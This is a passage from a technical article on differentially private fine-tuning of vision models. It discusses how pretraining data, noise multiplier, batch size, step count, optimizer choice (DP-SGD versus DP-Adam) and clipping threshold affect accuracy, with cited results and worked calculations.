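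Comparisons of whole networks agree with this explanation. De and colleagues found that models with higher pretraining accuracy were also consistently better after private fine-tuning. In *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features*, Mehta, Krichene and colleagues (2022) show that the accuracy lost to privacy can be small. They trained only a head, on frozen features from networks pretrained on JFT, a very large internal Google dataset. On the full CIFAR-100, they reached 88.1% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 90.6% without privacy.

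Part of that success comes from a better optimizer. With a frozen backbone, fitting the head is a simple convex problem, and the optimizer can use more information than the gradient. Mehta and colleagues compute the covariance matrix of the features once, add noise to it, and use it to rescale every noisy gradient. Ten passes over the data were enough. With a tenth of the images, as in the running example, the noise would affect the result much more.

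### Matching the pretraining images to the task

A backbone's accuracy without privacy can be a misleading guide to its accuracy with privacy. The main experiment of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues covers 591,884 chest radiographs from five datasets. They fine-tuned all weights of the same ConvNeXt-Small from five starting points, and found these average AUROC values:

| Starting weights | ε ≤ 1 | No privacy |
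|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.1 | 63.9 |
| ImageNet photographs, with labels | 66.8 | 84.6 |
| Web images, without labels (DINOv3) | 73.2 | 85.7 |
| Chest radiographs, with labels | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Chest radiographs, with labels, pretrained with DP-SGD | 77.2 | 84.4 |

Without privacy, the four pretrained networks are within three points of each other, so any of them might be a reasonable choice. At ε ≤ 1, they are up to 15 points apart. The advantage of pretraining on radiographs over ImageNet was largest on the smallest dataset (12,000 training images), where it reached 31 points.

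The study separates two reasons for this. Replacing ImageNet pretraining with DINOv3 changes the training objective, from predicting labels to learning without them, and gained 6.4 points at ε ≤ 1. Pretraining on radiographs instead of ImageNet changes the domain and gained 15.3 points. Each comparison also changes something else. DINOv3 was trained on about 1.7 billion images, far more than ImageNet has, so its gain is not due to the objective alone. The radiograph networks had learned to predict the same five findings as the final task and started fine-tuning with a head already trained for them, so some of the 15.3 points must come from that head. A hospital with a new set of labels would start from an untrained head and should expect a smaller gain.

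Pretraining images from a related domain also have to resemble the target data fairly closely to be the better choice. When the researchers trained on four datasets and tested on a fifth from intensive care, the network pretrained on ImageNet scored 67.4 at ε ≤ 1 and the one pretrained on radiographs scored 66.2.

The starting weights mattered much more than the size of the network. Replacing ConvNeXt-Small with a smaller version changed AUROC by 1.7 points on average. Someone with a few thousand private images from a specialized field would probably gain more by looking for a backbone pretrained in that field than by looking for a bigger one.

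### Whether the pretraining data are public

This approach relies on pretraining data that the privacy guarantee does not cover. In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022), Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini argue that images anyone can download from the web should not necessarily count as public, since the people in them may never have agreed to this use. They also argue that the usual benchmarks resemble the pretraining data too closely for good results on them to be strong evidence of performance on sensitive data such as medical scans.

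Pretraining on web images raises a legitimate privacy concern. Bu and colleagues warn that pretrained models can memorize and reproduce faces, addresses and phone numbers from their training data, even after filtering. Some companies use internal collections and don't release the resulting models, but then nobody else can reproduce the results, and the data may be just as personal.

De and colleagues removed exact and near duplicates of ImageNet images from JFT before pretraining to reduce overlap with the benchmark. Several of their results improved when they did this more thoroughly, so copied images don't explain the high accuracy. But the two datasets are still broadly similar, because both consist of ordinary photographs of common objects.

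Testing on less similar data is a better way to address the objection, and the results partly confirm it. Public pretraining helps on unfamiliar images, but much less than CIFAR results suggest. On SVHN with 1,000 images, the best ViT-B/16 result of Tobaben and colleagues at ε = 1 was 25.1%, against 91.6% without privacy. On radiographs, ImageNet pretraining raised AUROC at ε ≤ 1 from 52.1 to 66.8, still far below what a matching backbone achieves.

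Addressing the concern about consent requires protecting the pretraining images too. In *ViP*, Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) pretrained a vision transformer with DP-SGD at ε = 8 on 233 million web images from the LAION collection. Many methods of learning without labels compare images within a batch, which breaks the clipping bound, as batch normalization does. Yu and colleagues instead used a masked autoencoder, which hides 75% of an image and learns to reconstruct the hidden part. Its loss for each image depends only on that image.

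They also started from a network trained on computer-generated textures, which contain no personal information. This initialization was essential for large models. It let larger networks learn clearly better features despite the longer noise vector, while increasing network size helped much less when training started from random weights.

ViP shows that private pretraining is possible, but with a large loss of accuracy. After private fine-tuning on ImageNet at ε = 8, ViP reached 50.3% accuracy, while De and colleagues reached 86.7% at the same budget with a larger, non-privately pretrained network. The network trained on textures alone reached 48.9%, so the 233 million web images added only 1.4 points in this test. ViP's privacy guarantee is also per image, not per person.

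Bu and colleagues reduce the performance loss from private pretraining by first pretraining on a public part of the data, about 10%, and then continuing with DP-SGD on the rest. The privately pretrained radiograph network in the table above has the best result for a specialized task. It was pretrained at ε = 7.93, which lowered AUROC by about 5 points compared with ordinary pretraining on the same radiographs. When fine-tuned at ε ≤ 1, it still scored 4 points higher than DINOv3. If a patient has images in both the pretraining and fine-tuning sets, the two privacy guarantees combine into one that is much weaker than the ε ≤ 1 of the fine-tuning run.

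## Setting the noise multiplier, batch size and number of steps

Once the network and its trainable parameters are chosen, a run still needs a noise multiplier σ, a batch size B and a number of steps T. For a given ε and δ, only two of these can be chosen freely, because B and T determine the smallest σ that meets the privacy target, as calculated by the privacy accountant. A larger σ gives more privacy than the target requires but reduces accuracy.

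### What one setting costs in terms of the others

When σ is well above 1, the Gaussian-DP approximation is μ ≈ q√T/σ. To keep μ fixed (at 0.268 in the running example), σ must grow in proportion to B and to √T. Averaging the gradient divides the noise by B, so the noise in the average hardly depends on B and grows with √T.

The table starts from the running example with FiLM, 500 images per batch and 100 steps. Noise length is the length of the noise vector in one averaged gradient, as a multiple of the clipping threshold. The values of σ are accurate to about 1%.

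| Change | B | T | σ | Noise length | Image gradients computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 100 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 50,000 |
| Double the batch | 1,000 | 100 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 100,000 |
| Double the steps | 500 | 200 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 100,000 |
| Double the batch, halve the steps | 1,000 | 50 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 50,000 |
| Double the batch, quarter the steps | 1,000 | 25 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 25,000 |

The last row is close to a rule of thumb from Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*: doubling q and dividing T by four leaves the budget nearly unchanged at the same σ. They summarize a run by the single number κ² = q²T/(2σ²) and approximate its budget as

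$$\varepsilon\approx\kappa^2+2\kappa\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}.$$

For the full-batch run with σ = 37.3, the formula gives 1.32, the same value as the textbook Rényi conversion. It is therefore good for comparing settings mentally but too loose for calibrating the final run.

The rule that a constant κ gives a constant ε also fails when σ is small. Sander and colleagues lowered σ with κ held constant and found that ε stayed flat until σ reached about 2, then rose steeply. When σ is above 4, halving both σ and the batch size halves the computation with almost no effect on ε. They conclude that the efficient range for σ is between 2 and 4, and the running example's 3.94 is just inside it.

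Settings taken from a larger dataset can give much weaker privacy on a small one, because the same batch is a larger share of the data. Sander and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch on CIFAR-10 with σ = 3, B = 4,096 and T = 2,500, using δ = 1/N. With all 50,000 images, ε was 7.1 and accuracy was 74.0%. With 5,000 images and the same σ, B and T, ε was 150.3 and accuracy was 59.9%.

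### How large the noise is compared with the gradient

Full-batch training is the easiest case to calculate. Every image takes part in every step, so σ = 37.3 for 100 steps whatever the size of the dataset. Dividing gradients by the clipping threshold gives each a length of at most 1, so their average, the signal, also has a length of at most 1. The noise vector has d independent entries with standard deviation σ/N, and its length is close to

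$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt d}{N}=\frac{37.3\times\sqrt{115{,}300}}{5{,}000}=\frac{37.3\times 339.6}{5{,}000}\approx 2.5 .$$

The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Trained | 5,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| FiLM and head | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Whole backbone and head | 69 | 6.9 |

Ten times as many images make the noise ten times smaller.

The true signal is usually well below 1. For example, a head at its first step might have 50 images in each of 100 classes. The task is about as easy as it can be if all images of a class have identical features and the features of different classes are orthogonal. Even then, clipping leaves every gradient with length 1, but their average has length 0.1 because images of different classes mostly change different weights. The noise under FiLM is then 25 times as long as the signal.

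### Why the model can still learn

The noise vector is long because it has 115,300 components, but its standard deviation in any single direction is only σ/N = 0.0075. The signal has length 0.1 and lies in one direction, so it is about 13 times the noise's standard deviation there.

Taking more steps also increases the signal relative to the noise. If the gradient stayed the same, the total signal after 100 steps would be 100 times as long as after one step, but the total noise would be only ten times as long because it is independent at each step. In the idealized example, the signal would then have length 10 and the noise length 25. The noise is still longer, but only its component along an image's features affects that image's scores.

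With the head's scores measured in units of the learning rate times the length of the features, the correct class's score is about 1.0 higher than any other after 100 steps with unchanged gradients. The noise in each score has standard deviation σ√T/N = 0.075, so the noise in the difference between two scores has standard deviation 0.106. The correct class is therefore ahead by 9.5 standard deviations, even though the noise vector is longer than the signal.

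Real features separate the classes less cleanly. Suppose an image's features have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of its own class and 0.4 with those of every other class. The correct class's lead shrinks to 0.2, or 1.9 standard deviations, and on average about three of the 99 other classes score higher than the correct one. With 50,000 images, the same lead would be 19 standard deviations. This model is crude because actual training recomputes the gradients and can concentrate on images that are still misclassified, but it explains why both the features and the number of images matter so much.

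In general, the lead in this model is

$$\frac{\text{shots}\times\mu}{\sqrt2}\times(\text{difference in similarity})$$

standard deviations, and T has dropped out. Doubling the steps doubles the accumulated signal, but it also requires a σ that is 1.41 times larger, so the accumulated noise doubles as well. The budget and the dataset fix the overall ratio of signal to noise, and T only determines how many steps share it.

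A single full-batch step would have the same overall ratio, with σ = 3.73 and a noise length of 0.25, but it would still be a poor way to train. The gradient at the starting point gives little information about which direction to take after a large move, so training needs several steps to recompute it along the way.

Full fine-tuning works less well because the head's gradient now shares the clipping limit with the gradients of 85.8 million backbone weights, and all of those weights drift at random. The noise length of 69 can mislead about the cause, since each head weight gets exactly as much noise as before.

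### The best number of steps for a fixed batch

The simple model does not determine the best number of steps. De and colleagues measured it in 2022 for a 16-layer Wide-ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. They fixed the batch size at 4,096, varied σ, and trained at each setting until the privacy budget was used up, retuning the learning rate each time. Validation accuracy peaked at a σ of about 3.0, which allowed about 2,500 steps. Larger values of σ allowed more steps but gave lower accuracy.

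Accuracy on the training images peaked at the same point, so overfitting was not the cause. Without privacy, more steps almost always improve training accuracy. The model above cannot explain the decline because it assumes a constant gradient.

De and colleagues also noticed that the best number of steps was roughly proportional to ε when they kept the other settings constant. They relied on this later when they trained only the head of a large convolutional network on ImageNet. At ε = 8 they used 4,000 steps with σ = 9.1, and at ε = 4 they used 2,000 steps. For the CIFAR-10 network, the rule would give about 300 steps at ε = 1, with a σ of about 6.

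More recent results support the direction but not the proportion. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026) uses an optimizer that rescales gradients with estimates of the loss's curvature. These are the best numbers of steps in *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026), again with batches of 4,096:

| Dataset and network | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
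| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 840 | 1,320 | 1,920 | 2,640 |
| SVHN, Wide-ResNet | 1,360 | 1,870 | 2,040 | 3,400 |
| UTKFace (photographs of faces), ResNet-20 | 550 | 850 | 900 | 1,700 |

An eightfold increase in ε raises the best T only about threefold, which is closer to the square root of ε.

The best σ also depends on the optimizer. In *DP-MicroAdam*, Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers (2025) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment at ε = 8 with several optimizers, this time without retuning the learning rate for each σ. DP-SGD reached its highest accuracy, 71.0%, at σ = 4 and was five points lower at σ = 8. DP-Adam, the private version of Adam, did best at σ = 5 and was only two points lower at σ = 8.

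None of these networks is a vision transformer, so the figure of 2,500 steps is of little use here. A pretrained backbone needs far less training than a network that starts from random weights, and the running example has a tenth of the images and an eighth of the ε. There is probably still a best T for a given batch size, and it is probably still lower when ε is small.

### Large batches when the number of steps is fixed

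Most advice on DP-SGD favours large batches. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, explain why by splitting the random error of the estimated gradient in two. If one divides the noisy sum by q, so that it estimates the sum over the whole dataset, each coordinate has variance

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{q^2}\operatorname{Var}(\text{batch sum})}_{\text{from drawing a batch}}\;+\;\underbrace{\left(\frac{\sigma}{q}\right)^2}_{\text{from privacy noise}}$$

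with the clipping threshold set to 1. The first part always falls as the batch grows. For the second part, a larger q requires a larger σ, and the two effects work against each other. Räisä and colleagues prove that they cancel exactly in the limit of many steps. With fewer steps, their numerical results show that σ/q falls as the batch grows. So for a fixed T, a larger batch reduces the total variance, and the only price is computing time.

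Increasing the batch size sometimes barely reduces the privacy noise. In the running example with 100 steps, σ/q is 39.4 for batches of 500 and 37.3 for the full batch, so ten times the computation reduces the noise by only 5%. Sampling error doesn't justify a larger batch either, because its length in the average gradient is at most 0.04, compared with 2.7 for the privacy noise.

Batches can also be too small. With 100 images per batch and 100 steps, σ would have to be about 1, and σ/q would be around 50 or higher. When σ is below 2, as it is here, training uses up the privacy budget quickly.

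*How to DP-fy ML* recommends using the largest batch size and number of epochs that the available compute allows, starting from the values for non-private training and scaling both up. One then computes σ from the privacy budget and searches only over the learning rate. To save compute, one can tune with a small batch and then multiply B and σ by the same factor for the final run. The guide assumes that this scaling leaves accuracy about the same as long as the batch is large enough, although the privacy loss is very different.

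Sander and colleagues tested that assumption by training from scratch. At a fixed number of steps and a fixed ratio σ/B, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost constant over a range of batch sizes, and on ImageNet it fell slightly as the batch grew. Large batches therefore seem to help DP-SGD mainly because they permit a large σ, not because they give better gradients. The team could therefore choose settings for batches of 16,384 by training with batches of 128, using 1/128 of the compute. With a σ of about 0.02, the small runs have almost no privacy protection, so they are safe only on public data.

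They then varied the number of steps at a constant privacy budget. Switching from 72,000 steps with batches of 16,384 to 18,000 steps with batches of 32,768 raised ImageNet accuracy from 36.1% to 39.2% at ε = 8, with half the compute. In their low-compute simulations, 9,000 steps were clearly too few and 288,000 too many. Using larger batches and fewer steps can therefore work better, as long as the number of steps stays above some minimum.

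### Small batches when the number of epochs is fixed

Computing time depends mostly on how many images the network processes, so a limited computing budget limits the number of epochs. For a fixed number of epochs, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps.

*Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2020) describes when taking fewer steps with larger batches makes no difference. One step with batch size kB, learning rate kη and noise multiplier √k·σ has about the same privacy loss as k steps with batch size B, learning rate η and noise multiplier σ, and it adds the same amount of noise to the parameters. The signal is also the same if the gradient barely changes over the k small steps. If the gradient does change, the small steps have the advantage of using up-to-date gradients.

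Rehn and colleagues studied this setting with pretrained vision transformers, FiLM and DP-Adam. They first tried the usual way of choosing the batch size B, which is to plot the noise in the averaged gradient, σ/B, against B and pick the point where the curve levels off. With a fixed number of epochs, the curve never levels off, so this method always selects the full batch, which gave worse accuracy than smaller batches.

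They propose looking at the cumulative noise σ√T instead. Over E epochs, the steps add up about E gradients for each image, whatever the batch size, so the amount of signal is roughly constant and σ√T is the noise to compare it with. For the running example with 10 epochs and FiLM, the two measures behave like this:

| B | T | σ | Noise length per step | Cumulative noise σ√T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
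| 5,000 | 10 | 11.8 | 0.8 | 37 |
| 2,500 | 20 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 38 |
| 500 | 100 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 39 |
| 250 | 200 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 40 |
| 100 | 500 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 42 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 9.6 | 45 |

The noise per step is more than three times as high with batches of 500 as with the full batch, but the cumulative noise is only 6% higher, and the smaller batches allow ten times as many steps.

Rehn and colleagues call the flat part of this curve a noise plateau. It follows from the approximation at the start of this section. With E epochs, q equals E/T, and σ ≈ q√T/μ becomes

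$$\sigma\sqrt T\approx\frac{E}{\mu},$$

which does not contain B at all. For 10 epochs it is 10/0.268 = 37. The approximation holds while σ is large, and tight privacy keeps σ large even for fairly small batches. At ε = 8, the plateau is much shorter. The full batch then has a cumulative noise of 6.0 and batches of 500 have about 9, because σ is already below 1.

More epochs extend the plateau for the same reason. With 32 epochs and batches of 500, the running example needs a σ of about 6.8 and accumulates only about 2% more noise than with the full batch.

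Cumulative noise alone would still favour the full batch slightly. But Rehn and colleagues found that accuracy also requires a minimum number of steps, regardless of the number of epochs. This minimum was about 20 in their experiment on the full CIFAR-100, and it can differ between datasets. An 8-epoch run with full batches has only 8 steps, which explains why the full batch did badly.

One rule for choosing the batch size is to take the smallest batch whose cumulative noise is still close to the lowest possible value, as long as the run has at least the minimum number of steps. This favours smaller batches when ε is low and larger ones when there are more epochs. In the tests reported with the rule, the best batch size was likewise smaller at small ε and grew with the number of epochs, most quickly when there were few.

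This is compatible with the finding that T should be lower when ε is small, because De and colleagues fixed the batch size and let the amount of computation vary, while Rehn and colleagues fixed the amount of computation. De and colleagues also saw part of the same trade-off. For small batches, the best number of epochs was constant, so a larger batch meant fewer steps. Beyond a certain batch size, the best number of steps stopped falling and larger batches needed more epochs. For a network and dataset on which a batch size of 16,384 gave the highest accuracy, they recommended about 2,048 to anyone short of computing time.

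The evidence for the rule is strongest for small networks. Rehn and colleagues measured cumulative noise and the minimum number of steps with ViT-Tiny (about 5 million parameters) on 50,000 images from CIFAR-100 and 87,000 from the scene dataset SUN397. They also trained ViT-Base over a grid of batch sizes and clipping thresholds. Across the two networks, no single batch size was best in all conditions. They did not report a minimum number of steps for ViT-Base on 5,000 images.

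For the running example at 10 epochs, the rule suggests batches of about 250 to 500, or 100 to 200 steps. Smaller batches would add little noise according to the table, but the grids of Rehn and colleagues start at 256, so there is no direct evidence for batches below that size.

With a dataset this small, the limit on epochs may not matter much, because 100 full-batch steps take 500,000 image gradients, compared with about 10 million in the CIFAR-10 run of De and colleagues. The full batch has 5% less noise than batches of 500 with the same number of steps. It also makes Poisson subsampling unnecessary, since every image is in every batch. These are good reasons to use the full batch if there is enough compute, but the number of steps should stay at 100, rather than the number of epochs at 10.

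### How the learning rate changes with the batch size

The learning rate should usually rise with the batch size, because a run with larger batches has fewer steps to move the weights the same distance. For DP-SGD, De and colleagues found that the best learning rate was proportional to the batch size B for small batches and constant for large ones. The best rate stopped rising at the same batch size at which the best number of epochs began to grow. This fits Tramèr and Boneh's argument that one step with a batch k times larger replaces k steps and needs a learning rate k times larger.

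When Sander and colleagues changed the number of steps at a constant budget, they scaled the learning rate in inverse proportion, from 8 at 72,000 steps to 32 at 18,000. For DP-Adam, Rehn and colleagues often found the best learning rate to be proportional to the square root of the batch size. Panda and colleagues proposed a linear scaling rule to make the hyperparameter search less demanding, and found that batch size mattered little once the learning rate followed this rule.

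Learning rate schedules and other refinements seem less important. De and colleagues saw no benefit from lowering the learning rate during training, and weight decay and dropout made their results worse. Sander and colleagues' best ImageNet run also used a constant learning rate and no momentum.

### DP-SGD or DP-Adam

DP-SGD and DP-Adam respond differently to a change in ε. Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026) analysed this difference in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* using stochastic differential equations, which approximate training's many small, noisy steps as a continuous random motion. They studied DP-SignSGD as a simpler stand-in for DP-Adam. DP-SignSGD uses only the sign of each entry of the noisy gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount.

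If someone tunes a run at one ε and then changes ε without retuning, DP-SGD converges at the same speed as before, but its final loss exceeds the minimum by an amount that grows like 1/ε². DP-SignSGD converges at a speed proportional to ε, and its excess loss grows only like 1/ε. DP-SignSGD is therefore better below some critical ε and DP-SGD is better above it, unless the random variation between batches is so large that DP-SignSGD is better at every ε. In an experiment on film reviews, the critical ε fell from 1.12 with batches of 48 to 0.79 with batches of 80.

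With both methods retuned for each ε, they reach about the same loss. The best learning rate η for DP-SGD is proportional to ε as long as privacy noise dominates, while the best learning rate for DP-SignSGD does not depend on ε. Each DP-SGD step adds noise with standard deviation ησ/B to each parameter, and σ is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so η has to fall with ε to limit the noise.

Too narrow a learning-rate search can make DP-SGD look worse than it is. In one experiment by Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues, it did much worse than the other optimizers at small ε because the best learning rate was below the smallest value they had tried. It caught up when they widened the search. DP-Adam behaved like DP-SignSGD throughout. The tests on real data used logistic regression on text, so they support the theory for simple models but do not show how a vision transformer would behave.

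There is reason to expect the same in the running example. Adam normally uses its estimate of gradient size to give parameters with small gradients larger steps relative to those gradients. With B = 500, the privacy noise in each entry of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of 3.94/500 = 0.0079. A typical entry of the signal is only 0.0029 even if the signal has length 1, and 0.0003 if it has length 0.1. Adam's estimate is therefore almost entirely noise and nearly the same for every parameter.

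Hudişteanu and colleagues describe this as the main weakness of DP-Adam, since it takes nearly uniform steps and loses the advantage that Adam has without privacy. In this regime, DP-Adam is close to DP-SGD with momentum and a learning rate 1/0.0079 ≈ 127 times larger. Rehn and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.001 to 0.02 for DP-Adam and from 0.1 to 20 for DP-SGD, which is consistent with such a factor.

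The same division explains why the learning rate needs no retuning when ε falls. A lower ε raises σ, so Adam divides by a larger number and the effective rate falls automatically. The division also explains the scaling with √B. At a fixed number of epochs, σ/B is proportional to 1/√B on the noise plateau, so a DP-Adam rate proportional to √B has the same effect as a DP-SGD rate proportional to B.

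### Optimizers that correct for the noise

DP-AdamBC is one of several methods designed to restore Adam's advantage. It subtracts the known variance of the privacy noise from Adam's estimate. In a test cited by Hudişteanu and colleagues, which used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 7, DP-AdamBC reached 63.4% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for DP-Adam and 65.3% for DP-SGD.

DP-MicroAdam updates only about 1% of the parameters in each step, those with the largest entries in the noisy gradient. It stores the remaining entries in a buffer and adds them to the next gradient. A consistent signal builds up in the buffer until it is large enough to be selected, while the noise partly cancels. As with DP-Adam, this uses no extra privacy budget.

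Hudişteanu and colleagues used it to fine-tune DeiT vision transformers on all of CIFAR-100 at ε = 8. They compared it with SPARTA, the sparse method described earlier, and with DP-BiTFiT, which trains only bias terms:

| Method | DeiT-Tiny | DeiT-Small | DeiT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MicroAdam | 71.7 | 78.8 | 83.6 |
| SPARTA | 70.5 | 76.7 | 80.4 |
| DP-BiTFiT | 69.8 | 75.4 | 78.5 |
| No privacy | 84.9 | 88.2 | 90.5 |

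DP-MicroAdam's three-point lead on DeiT-Base may not be due to the optimizer, because it used batches of about 4,096 while the other two methods used batches of 500. The comparison also does not include ordinary DP-SGD or DP-Adam on the same transformers. On CIFAR-10, SPARTA was better with DeiT-Tiny and about equal with the larger models.

There is also little reason to expect the same gain at ε = 1, since picking out the largest entries is harder when nearly all of them are noise. On a Wide-ResNet trained from scratch, DP-MicroAdam was slightly ahead of DP-SGD at ε = 4 and above, but at ε = 2 it reached 50.5%, against 52.4% for DP-SGD.

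For the running example, plain DP-Adam is the safer choice. Rehn and colleagues used it in a nearly identical experiment, searching eight learning rates between 0.001 and 0.02, and the best rate should need little adjustment if the target ε changes. Anyone who prefers DP-SGD should search a wider range and try lower rates if the smallest one tested works best.

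## Setting the clipping threshold

The clipping threshold C affects accuracy but not ε, and published advice about it conflicts. Researchers have chosen values from 0.005 to more than 40 for fine-tuning vision transformers. Differences between their tasks explain much of the disagreement. A small threshold works well when the model learns most images easily, and less well when many images stay hard to classify.

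### Clipping bias and noise

A large clipping threshold C raises the noise relative to the gradients, while a small one distorts their sum. De and colleagues point out that this trade-off ends once C is below the length of the shortest gradient. Lowering C further does not change the normalized update, because every gradient in it already has length 1.

A small C biases the gradient, and more steps or more images do not average this bias away. Suppose a model has one parameter x, which should equal the mean of three records with values 0, 0 and 3. If each record's loss is half its squared distance from x, its gradient is x minus the record's value. At the correct answer, x = 1, the gradients are 1, 1 and −2, which sum to zero. With C = 1, the last gradient is clipped to −1, so the sum is 1 and training pushes x down. x settles at 0.5, where the clipped gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. With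 C = 0.1, x settles at 0.05, close to the records' median of 0. Any C of at least 2 gives the correct answer.

Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, give a similar example. They also point out that DP-SGD often works well with a small threshold, although earlier analyses predicted a large bias. Symmetry is one possible reason. If the three values were 0, 1 and 2, the clipped gradients at x = 1 would cancel for every C.

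Without symmetry, some bias is unavoidable. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, prove that this bias adds a term of min(s², s⁴/C²) to the error, where s² is the variance of the single-image gradients. Once C exceeds s, the term falls as 1/C². Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, likewise show that training with a fixed C converges only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size can be balanced against the privacy noise.

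### The threshold with the smallest squared error

Rehn and colleagues derive the threshold that brings the noisy, clipped sum of gradients as close as possible to the true sum. The noise has mean zero, so the expected squared distance splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(C)=\sigma^2C^2d+\Big\lVert\sum_{i:\,\lVert g_i\rVert>C}(\lVert g_i\rVert-C)\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the noise, which has variance σ²C² in each of the d trained parameters. The second is the part of the sum that clipping removes, since every gradient longer than C loses the excess. Let G be the sum of the gradients longer than C, and let N be the sum of the same gradients after scaling each to length 1. The second term is then ‖G − CN‖². While C moves between two neighbouring gradient lengths, G and N stay the same, and the derivative is zero when

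$$2C\sigma^2d+2C\,N^\top N-2\,N^\top G=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad C^*=\frac{N^\top G}{N^\top N+\sigma^2 d}.$$

The best C either satisfies this equation or equals the length of one of the gradients. Rehn and colleagues use the formula only to explain their results, because computing it from private gradients would use privacy budget. *DC-SGD* (2025) uses a similar split to choose C during training. Its second term is the average squared length in excess of C. This term depends only on the distribution of gradient lengths, so it does not account for how gradients in different directions cancel.

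Take a full-batch FiLM run on 50,000 images, with d = 115,300 and σ = 37.3. Suppose the model already fits 30,000 of the images, whose gradients are shorter than 1. The other 20,000 gradients have length 10 and all point in the same direction. Then N has length 20,000, G has length 200,000, and

$$C^*=\frac{20{,}000\times200{,}000}{20{,}000^2+37.3^2\times115{,}300}=\frac{4\times10^9}{4\times10^8+1.604\times10^8}\approx7.14 .$$

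The two errors and their combined length, in thousands, show why the best value lies between the extremes:

| C | Noise | Removed by clipping | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 180 | 180 |
| 4 | 51 | 120 | 130 |
| 7.14 | 90 | 57 | 107 |
| 10 | 127 | 0 | 127 |

Tighter privacy changes σ, and it can also change the gradients:

| σ | Long gradients | Their length | C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.3 | 20,000 | 10 | 7.14 |
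| 74.6 | 20,000 | 10 | 3.84 |
| 74.6 | 20,000 | 20 | 7.68 |
| 74.6 | 40,000 | 10 | 7.14 |

Doubling σ, which lowers ε to about 0.5, reduces the best threshold, C*, from 7.14 to 3.84 if the gradients stay the same. But a model trained with more noise fits the images less well, and badly fitted images have longer gradients. In this example, C* rises above its original value if the long gradients grow in length by more than 86%, and it reaches 7.68 if they double. If the number of long gradients doubles instead, C* returns to 7.14.

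Rehn and colleagues connect the squared error to training progress. For gradient descent on a smooth loss with a small enough learning rate η, they prove that the expected loss after one step is at most

$$\mathcal L(\theta_t)-\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{MSE}(C).$$

A smaller squared error therefore guarantees more progress at a given learning rate.

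Squared error is still a poor guide for choosing C when the learning rate can change too, because it penalizes a sum that is merely too short, which a higher learning rate could correct. In the toy case, clipping the 20,000 long gradients shortens their sum without changing its direction. For every C up to 10, that sum has length 20,000C and the noise has length about 12,700C, so their ratio stays the same. With a suitable learning rate for each, all these thresholds would give much the same update. With a tenth of the images and the same σ, C* would be only 0.24 if the other gradients were shorter than that, mainly because shrinking an update that is mostly noise reduces its squared error.

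*On the Interaction Between Differential Privacy and Gradient Compression in Deep Learning* (2022) links the best C to the James–Stein estimator, which improves a noisy measurement by multiplying it by a number below 1. It also concludes that larger models need a much smaller C, which conflicts with the full fine-tuning results below.

### How clipping favours easy classes

Clipping also changes how much each image counts relative to the others, and a different learning rate cannot undo that. Rehn and colleagues measure the effect with the retained weight of a class y, which is the average factor by which clipping multiplies the gradients of its $n_y$ images:

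$$w_y(C)=\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right).$$

Hard images have longer gradients, so a small C reduces their weight more. Here are two classes with the same number of images, an easy one with gradients of length 2 and a hard one with gradients of length 20:

| C | Retained weight, easy class | Retained weight, hard class | Length of a hard gradient relative to an easy one |
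|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Raising C as far as 20 leaves the hard class's gradient-to-noise ratio at 1/σ, because each clipped gradient has length C and the noise has standard deviation σC. The easy class's ratio falls, and at C = 10 it is a fifth of what it was at C = 1. The hard class therefore gains a larger share of each update, which matters because all classes share one learning rate and a limited number of steps. A larger C also reduces the share contributed by images the model has already learned. At C = 0.1, by contrast, an image with a gradient of length 0.2 counts as much as one with a gradient of length 20.

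In the running example, a vector of 768 features has a length of about √768 ≈ 28 after layer normalization, if the learned scales are close to 1. At the first step, the head gives every class the same probability, so every image's gradient has a length of about 28. Later, if the model gives the correct class a probability of p, the head's gradient has a length between 28(1 − p) and about 39(1 − p). This length falls below 10 when p reaches roughly 64 to 75%, and below 1 when p reaches about 97%.

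In a noisy run with 100 classes, few images are likely to reach 97%. Thresholds of 1, 0.1 and 0.001 would then give nearly the same normalized updates, while a threshold of 10 would distinguish images the model has learned from those it has not. The learned scales of a real network could shift these numbers considerably, and FiLM adds the gradients of the normalization layers.

### Using a small fixed threshold

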